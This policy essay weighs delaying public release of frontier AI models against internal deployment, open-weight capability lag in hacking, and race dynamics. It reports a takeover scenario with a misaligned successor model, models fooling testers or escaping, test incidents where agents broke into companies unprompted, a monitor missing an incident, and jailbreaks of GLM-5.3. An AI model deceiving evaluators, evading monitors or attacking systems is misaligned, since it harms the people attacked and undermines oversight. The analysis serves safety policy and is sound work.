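*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends stricter control of internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from late June 2026 on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further. Its author argued tentatively that delaying public release can make the world less safe if the company keeps developing and using its models internally. The argument runs roughly as follows:

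1. A company uses its newest model internally before the public can, including for AI research.
2. This model helps to build its successor. Once it does all of the research, its goals determine the successor's goals.
3. Repeating this process eventually produces a model that could take over the world if the company released it to the public.
4. By then, it will probably be too late to stop the release.
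5. Safety efforts should therefore concentrate on the earlier model, before the company hands its research over to it.

A takeover could serve a goal that no human has, if the model is misaligned, or the goals of a few people, if they control the model. The scenario *AI 2027* illustrates the first possibility. In it, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5, and a later version kills humanity in 2030. A safety test in 2030 would come too late to prevent this. The scenario is not evidence that events will go this way.

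The second premise was not yet true of the models of mid-2026. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before release and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were not hard enough to establish the upper limit of the model's abilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

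As long as people direct the research, they can check the model's work and choose their own aims for its successor. The argument therefore applies less to Mythos than to a stage companies were approaching, in which people no longer direct the research.

The author gave four reasons for the fourth premise: a model this capable could appear safe in tests, it could outmaneuver the people who wanted to hold it back, companies and countries in a race would be eager to use it, and it could escape or be stolen. Each is plausible, but most would also weaken a check on internal use. A model that can fool the testers before public release can fool them before internal release too. The best reason for checking earlier is that an earlier model is weaker, so the check is more likely to work.

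The author also conceded that a model must be more capable to take over from inside a company than after a public release. Withholding a dangerous model could therefore give people some time, though the author thought they were very unlikely to be able to withhold it permanently.

### The gap between internal and public models

The five steps show at most that a check at public release is not enough. The author's claim that delay does harm relies on a separate argument about the gap between the best model a company uses internally and the best one available to the public.

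When a company's internal models are far ahead of its public ones, the few people who can use them have abilities that nobody else can match, which concentrates power. Society also has less time to react, because voters, officials and outside researchers judge AI by the models they can use. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, which contributes to the lack of an effective response. Outside safety researchers also have only older models to study and use in their work, and the public can't use the newer ones to inform themselves or coordinate.

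Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and had still not released it to the public four months later, when the author was writing. The author thought it would probably have been best to release it soon after training. A limited release to selected organizations brought some of the benefits of a public release but, in the author's view, missed most of them, because only general use shows what a model can do and makes all of society aware of it.

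The argument for prompt release is more convincing about public awareness than about power. People learn about a model by using it, as they did when they discovered GPT-4o's flattery. Prompt release would narrow the company's advantage over the public, but the company would still have more computing power than its customers and could run many more copies of the model. It could also start using the next version internally the following day.

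### Misuse, rivals and the hope of a slower pace

Public release also gives a model to people who want to do harm. The author accepted that delaying the first models with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe would probably reduce the risk in the short term. The effect over one to five years is less clear, because people learn about the risks from each release and more defenders get to use the model. The balance also depends on the threat. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but refusing dangerous biological requests hinders defenders less than refusing dangerous cyber requests.

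A company could instead always give selected defenders a better model than the public has. The author thought this might be the best strategy against misuse, but that it would be expensive and hard to sustain. If the public models later improved suddenly, society would be less prepared than if they had improved gradually.

In June, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their test incidents, the author judged the risk of catastrophe from models at Mythos's level to be "quite low." The incidents don't refute that judgment, since no catastrophe followed, but they showed that models of this generation, with reduced safeguards, can break into companies that nobody told them to attack. The risk from a public model therefore depends heavily on whether its safeguards resist jailbreaks, and a developer that needs a few more months to strengthen them has a good reason to wait.

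The author thought the biggest drawback of public release might be that it speeds up rivals' research. Competitors could use a released model to automate their own work, or train their models on its outputs. Dangerous AI would then arrive sooner, and the leading company would have less time to work on safety before rivals caught up. The author guessed that the benefits of release still outweigh this drawback, and suggested safeguards that block the use of public models for frontier AI research. Anthropic has begun to try such safeguards. But they weaken the overall argument, because if only the company can use a model for AI research, the gap between the company and the public remains in the ability the argument is about.

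Delaying release might also be a first step toward slowing down AI development. The author found this very possible, and asked people who support delay for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves. A government that can already delay a public release may find it easier to control internal use later. Stix and colleagues offer some support for this. They reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed US and EU laws and found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. However, a rule that applies only to public release gives companies a reason to keep their best models to themselves, and it may lead officials to think they have dealt with the problem.

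### Restricting internal use

The post's subtitle contains the main reply to its argument: "Unless you also delay development and internal deployment." A company could require a model to pass its public-release tests before its own engineers use it. The check would then come when the author wanted it, and delaying public release would not widen the gap between the models used inside the company and those available to the public.

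Stix and colleagues described how a company could do this. It would test each model for scheming before internal use and give employees different levels of access according to need. One body would decide on internal deployment, and a separate team would oversee it day to day. The company would also tell selected government agencies what its internal models can do, and plan with them for emergencies.

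Companies showed in 2026 that they can restrict their own use of their models when they want to. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack and told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers could no longer query it. The company also delayed some of its most advanced training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped its hacking tests until it had better containment. Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test environment and alerts a person.

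Anthropic had started some of this work before the incidents came to light. From early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and blocked outgoing connections from its computing clusters by default. But it had overlooked its evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where it relied largely on a single layer of defense.

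These examples show that restriction is possible, but they fall short of what the reply requires, because the pauses lasted weeks and most of them followed a failure. The new monitoring is also imperfect. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's talk of a simulation as evidence that nothing real was at stake. Restricting internal use also means giving up the model's help with the company's most valuable work.

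It also gives up evidence, since a developer learns about a model's alignment by working with it. *Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledged this but recommended that companies start in settings where less is at stake than in AI research. A footnote suggested giving a model that can nearly or fully automate AI research to the public first and only then to the company's researchers, which reverses the order of closed development. The company would learn from ordinary use before using the model to build its successor, but the public would bear the early risks. The idea makes sense only for a model whose potential for misuse is tolerable. *Beware delaying public deployment* added that a model too dangerous for either setting may be too dangerous to train.

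Outsiders would also need a way to check that a company was keeping to its limits, and so far they depend on what the company lets them publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

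## How soon others build a model with the same abilities

Good security can keep a model's weights inside a company, but it can't stop another company from building a similar model. If the second company publishes its weights, anyone can use the ability the first was withholding. The capability lag is the time between a leading closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. This lag limits how long closed development can keep that ability from the public.

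The lag before others build a similar model matters most for abilities that criminals could use, such as hacking, and much less for ordinary faults. If a developer holds back a chatbot until it stops flattering people, its own users benefit even if a rival's chatbot still flatters.

### How an ability spreads

Announcing what a model can do helps rivals even if the developer doesn't release it, because they learn that they can probably build one with the same abilities and that money spent trying is less likely to be wasted. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 within about six months of its announcement.

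Leading developers may also reach an ability at nearly the same time without copying each other. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as an early version of Mythos Preview, but well behind the version Anthropic gave its partners.

Methods also spread through published papers, open-weight models and employees who change jobs. Companies can use some methods without inside knowledge. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, made its model GLM-5.3 better at finding security flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

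Falling costs then make an ability affordable to more people. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a PhD-level science test with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. The rate depends heavily on the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

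These are the costs of running a model, not training one, so they show how soon small companies, hobbyists and criminals can afford an ability that was once expensive, but don't directly show how fast rivals can catch up. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models on several general measures.

Rivals can also copy a released model by distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improving its Kimi K3 model with answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's uneven results fit the accusation. K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on advanced hacking, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company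 copying Fable would have collected few examples of that skill. This is weak evidence, however, because a company that had put little effort into training its model to hack would get the same results.

Closed development prevents distillation as long as outsiders can't query the model. It therefore slows rivals that copy, but not those that do their own research.

### Why a developer cannot take back open weights

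*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control over it. People can run copies on private computers that nobody monitors, and they can often remove the trained refusals easily. The lag therefore ends permanently when an open model with the same abilities appears.

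AISI also said that open weights let an organization run a model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job and rely on it not to change. Some safety research also requires the weights. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, because guardrails had stopped leading US models from helping, according to Axios.

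### AISI's measurements

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the two candidates for the most capable open model, and looked for closed models with similar results. It measured the lag as the time between the closed model's release and the open model's.

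The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as finding a weakness in a program or exploiting a website. Eighteen need only a general technical background, 25 need one to three years of experience in security, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

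The second part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack on its own. The main one, "The Last Ones," imitates a company's network of about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
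| Closest closed models on the 70 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Result on "The Last Ones" | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of a full-length run on the range (about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

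AISI concluded that the best open model trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network was longer than seven months, because it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. But on the tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much.

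AISI gave several reasons for caution:

- It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.
- It had fewer ranges than short tasks, so the seven-month figure rests on weaker evidence.
- When a model got stuck on a range, AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.
- The ranges had no defenders, and the models paid no penalty for setting off alarms.
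- The costs were based on advertised prices, which may differ from the real cost of running the models.
- The study covered only hacking, so it gives no lag for other dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons.

Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI only had to ask again a few times.

### A short lag and a wide gap

Also in July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) makes open models look much further behind.

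On "The Last Ones," K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it six or seven times. The institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. The leading US models took full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did.

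These results are consistent with the estimate of four to seven months. The estimate measures how old a closed model is when an open one matches it, while the joint assessment compared K3 with the newest closed models. The jumps in hacking ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April were among the largest AISI had ever seen, so a model only a few months behind could be far less capable. The assessment was also preliminary, and the US models ran without the safeguards that their public versions have.

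Epoch AI measured the April jump by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The jump was in writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, since its users also had far more money to spend on the search.

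If open models had kept improving at the old rate, four to seven months behind the trend, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared 11 to 14 months after it, between March and June 2027. Open models repeated the April jump sooner than that. AISI had warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether they would.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed time to test and strengthen its controls. Only selected security partners got access, under a tiered program. Z.ai had also used its GLM models to find more than 2,400 flaws in other people's software, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, according to Axios.

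*GLM-5.3* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, collects Z.ai's own benchmark results, which explain the company's concern. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. The leading US models had averaged about 76 percent in the joint assessment, so Z.ai had closed more than half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and those models, if the two sets of tests are comparable. GLM-5.3 also narrowly beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. That lead means little, because Epoch AI had already judged the benchmark essentially saturated.

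Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the delay as two added weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation. The license requires a security review only for companies that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service to others. This requirement does not stop criminals, who can ignore the license. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

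A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested the result of that work in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They reported that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion. But AISI and CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

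Two weeks gave Z.ai's partners a little time with the model but was much too short for the makers of widely used software to fix hundreds of serious flaws and get the repairs to users. The main hardware obstacle was also temporary. KIberblick put the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, which rules out an ordinary home computer but not a company or a well-funded criminal group.

### When open models caught up with Mythos

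Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived," and gave GLM-5.3 as their example. Other results suggest that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview but did not fully match it. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes Anthropic's own results this way. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still short of the leading models (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, AsiaOne, 2026). On Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Counting back from August, that would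 be early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out.

The next open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. Moonshot introduced it in late October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares it with Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new ranges with stronger defenses than "The Last Ones." *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details.

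| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network with antivirus software; the attacker starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Similar network; the attacker starts outside with no passwords | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

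On the second range, a successful Kimi run cost about $42. With so few attempts, AISI could not rule out modest differences between the models. Even 12 failures in 12 attempts are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate of up to 22 percent. The ranges had no active defenders, and AISI did not test how well the models write exploits.

Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model has now matched Mythos Preview at attacking simulated networks. That took about seven months from April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Open-weight models came close to it at writing exploits in less than five months.

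Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further with much more computing power, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so the wide gap that AISI and CAISI had found in July did not mean that K3's design had reached its limit. Moonshot also said that it had reduced the new model's offensive hacking ability before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Yet K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 and refused none of AISI's tasks. Removing an ability could in principle protect the public better than training a model to refuse, but Moonshot evidently left much of the hacking ability in place.

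AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held, since K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The main estimates are similar, even though they come from different tests.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability, combined from many benchmarks | 4 months |
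| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | About 4.5 months |

### The arithmetic of waiting

Let L be the capability lag in months, counted from when the leading developer finishes its model, and let T be the number of months the developer keeps the model closed. Defenders and the public then have the model for about L − T months before an open equivalent arrives. If T is greater than L, the open equivalent arrives first, and withholding the model no longer keeps the ability from the public.

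| Lag (L) | Closed for half a month | Closed for 3 months | Closed for 6 months | Closed for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.5 months left | 1 month left | None | None |
| 6 months | 5.5 | 3 | None | None |
| 8 months | 7.5 | 5 | 2 | None |
| 10 months | 9.5 | 7 | 4 | None |

OpenAI kept GPT-4 closed for six months. After a delay that long, the public would have a model for at most four months before an open equivalent appeared, based on the lags AISI measured in 2025, and for at most one month based on the lags of July 2026. If closed testing lasted a year, the minimum for a phase 3 drug trial, an open equivalent would exist by the time the model was released, whichever lag in the table applied.

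A developer that waits longer than the lag may make things worse for defenders. People would first get the ability from an open model with weak safeguards, before the developer released its version with better ones. Defenders would have no chance to use the ability before attackers had it too.

The formula assumes that rivals progress at the same speed whether or not the developer releases its model. But if they learn mainly by distilling that model, they can't start until it is released, and each month of delay also postpones the open equivalent by a month. The actual effect of delay is probably somewhere between these two cases. We can't tell where from AISI's figures, because they measure the time from the closed model's release, not from when it was finished.

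A limited release gives selected defenders more time because they don't have to wait for the public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, six weeks after it began using the model internally. If GLM-5.3 counts as the first open equivalent, L was about six months, and these defenders had access for nearly five of them. They would have had none of that time if Anthropic had kept the model fully closed until August.

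### Whether a few months are worth having

Tom Uren, a cybersecurity analyst, thought in June that the argument over restricting Mythos was already pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was careless enough to edit his résumé on a compromised server he used for attacks, and his instructions were often vague, but the models supplied the missing details. He claimed to be doing authorized security work, and the two models together flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions.

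Uren concluded from the case that routine hacking no longer requires a frontier model, since the man could have used an open model on his own computer. Uren also concluded that safeguards against hacking are generally unreliable, because criminals and legitimate testers make the same requests. Uren therefore wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 by improving the security of public and private computer systems, instead of concentrating on guardrails and export bans.

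The case is good evidence about ordinary crime with older models but weaker evidence about Mythos, because Uren accepted that open models could not yet run fully automated campaigns for attackers. His recommendation also gives a reason to value delay, because improving security across a whole economy takes time. If attackers get a powerful model five months later, defenders have five more months to do this work. AISI similarly described the lag as a short window in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare.

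How much the window helps depends on the defender. A browser maker can fix a flaw and send the update to its users within weeks. A hospital with old equipment may need years, so a few months help it less. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, says that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was more optimistic about open models because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

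The months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3 offer some evidence about what happens when other developers catch up. More than a month after the release, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, noted that little seemed to have changed. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if the Mythos weights had become public in April. He thought hacking would have increased, but by speeding up existing trends rather than through a sudden break.

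A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October." By October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely held his view but was nervous about it. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also described an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. An exploit is only one step in a crime, since an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

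It is hard to say how much of Black October was due to GLM-5.3, because defenders were also using closed models to search for flaws then, and a disclosure often means someone found a flaw in order to fix it. The bigger problem with Lambert's argument about April is that defenders had been repairing software with Mythos for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3 came out. If the damage was limited, their work may be part of the reason, and an open release in April would have deprived them of that time.

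This defense of delay is most convincing for hacking, where people can fix the weaknesses that a model finds. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because nothing like a software update can protect the population from them, and AISI's measurements don't show how soon open models will catch up in biology.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into the well-secured network that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had both failed to breach, and it succeeded in every run it completed. AISI expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's closed frontier during 2027, which gives defenders a rough date for when to expect open-weight models with similar hacking abilities.

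## Competition, and rules that would make every developer wait

A developer that holds back a dangerous model protects the public only while every other developer with a similar model does the same. Suppose N developers each have such a model, and each independently decides to release it with probability p. The probability that they all hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one releases is

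1 − (1 − p)^N

With five developers and p = 0.2, the probability that at least one releases is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent, although each developer is four times as likely to wait as to release. If one of the five becomes certain to wait, the figure falls only to 59 percent. To bring it below 10 percent, all five would have to cut their probability of release to about 2 percent.

The weakest assumption is that developers decide independently. They read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often reach the same decision. If all five always decided alike, the probability of a release would be 20 percent. They also influence one another. Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private after talking to other researchers, but a company that expects a rival to release soon has less reason to wait. The probability of a release also grows over time, because a developer that holds back this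 year has to decide again next year. If p is 0.2 per year and nothing else changes, the probability that someone releases within three years is 96 percent.

### The most optimistic developer decides for everyone

A developer may release a dangerous model because it honestly misjudges the risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) showed that such mistakes become more likely as more people can act alone. In its model, each of N agents estimates the value of an action to the world and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimate is the true value, V*, plus a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative.

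Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. If the action is harmful (V* < 0), a single agent wrongly goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The formula above then gives the probability that at least one agent does.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One agent deciding alone will make the mistake 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the probability that at least one does is about 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent. The risk grows even though no agent in the model is selfish, careless or biased, because the highest estimate determines the outcome and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

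The unilateralist's curse is worse when nobody can undo the action, so it applies more strongly to publishing a model's weights than to offering hosted access. The model of the curse fits AI companies badly in two respects. It assumes that agents care only about the common good, while companies also profit from a release, which should make them readier to go ahead. It also assumes that who acts makes no difference, but a hosted AI model with good filters is less dangerous than an equally capable one that anyone can download.

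A developer can allow for the curse by requiring a more favorable estimate before it acts. In a version of the model where true values are also normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. Two agents should each require at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1. Agents can also pool their evidence, take a vote or defer to an authority. But Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that deferring to national laws recreates the problem between countries, because the country with the most favorable view of the action will allow it.

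They also raised an objection to their own advice, which is that people who act alone are sometimes right to do so. Galileo defied the Church, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends such people in general. The objection is somewhat persuasive in AI, where an agreement among a few leading companies to keep their best models to themselves would also give those companies more power. It is less persuasive when the action is publishing something that helps people attack hospitals.

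### A race in which safety costs speed

Competition can also change how careful developers want to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

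A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. By lowering its precautions by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

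s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions. The winner is less careful when there are more rivals or more enmity, and more careful when μ is higher, because skill then matters more than skipping precautions.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to μ = 1. At that value, dropping all precautions gives a team an advantage equal to the difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

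| Teams and enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows any team's capability | If each knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages are not forecasts, but they show which conditions make the race more dangerous. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. Knowledge of capabilities increases it, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When capabilities are public, the leader can be completely safe and still expect to win only if it is far ahead of the second team. That is a problem for an industry in which even open-weight models are only months behind.

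The result seems to favor developing AI models in secret, since rivals then know less about where they stand. But the paper acknowledges that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. The paper's model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. That assumption looks doubtful today, when several companies keep overtaking one another.

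### When rivals can agree to be careful

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, allows that the race between AI companies may have no end. It argues that many of these companies would prefer a safer industry but fear losing ground if they alone are careful. Being careful here includes delaying a release until the company has established that the release does not endanger the public.

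Imagine two companies, each deciding whether to wait. Let t be the probability that one company assigns to its rival waiting. The outcomes are worth a to it if both wait, b if it waits alone, c if it releases alone and d if both release. It should wait if

t × a + (1 − t) × b > t × c + (1 − t) × d

Waiting therefore becomes more attractive if a developer trusts its rival more (t), gains more from waiting together (a), loses less from waiting alone (b), gains less from releasing alone (c), or does worse when both release (d).

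Suppose that a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2. Each company would be better off if both waited, but it will wait only if it thinks its rival is more than 67 percent likely to do so. A penalty of 1 for releasing early reduces c to 2 and d to 1, which lowers that threshold to 33 percent. Each company also knows that its rival faces the same penalty, so it has more reason to expect the rival to wait.

To examine a bad case, Askell and colleagues treated companies as if they cared only about profit, though they said they didn't believe this. They also assumed at least a moderate advantage to being first, while noting that late entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader. If so, companies have less reason to rush. Real companies can also be more or less careful, may neglect safety without meaning to, and cannot always tell whether a rival is keeping its word.

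The last problem is serious for an agreement to keep models closed, since much of what matters happens inside the companies. Among older industries, American nuclear power has a better reputation for self-regulation than the chemical industry, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear industry's program and impose penalties.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

A company can also try to stay out of the race by not selling any products. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to Fortune (2024), they promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles."

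In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, whereas SSI could concentrate on research and come out only when it was ready. He also thought that staying out of the market put SSI at less of a disadvantage than people assumed. SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals, but they used much of their computing power to serve customers and employed large staffs to build and sell products. Patel answered that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

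In the same interview, Sutskever moved away from the original plan. Asked whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, he said "Maybe." He said it might not because the work could take a long time and because there was value in powerful AI being out in the world. Even if SSI did, he expected to release the result gradually and let it learn on the job, with some trial and error.

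He said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance." He thought that people, including most AI researchers, find it hard to imagine systems much more powerful than those they use, and that reading an essay about such a system is no substitute for seeing one. He predicted that as AI became visibly powerful, companies would grow more cautious, fierce competitors would work together on safety, and governments and the public would want to act. He said only that this change of mind might affect SSI's plans.

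If Sutskever is right, a company that hides its most powerful model also hides the best evidence for persuading its rivals to slow down. This drawback of closed development is not included in the race models.

SSI has so far kept to the original plan. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) found that by November 25, 2026, the company had published no model, product or paper. An investor had said that SSI would launch a model in August, but none appeared. By FutureSearch's count, SSI has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion in July from the chip maker Nvidia, in a deal that will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. In announcing the deal, Nvidia (2026) and SSI still described SSI as a "straight-shot" company with "one goal and one product."

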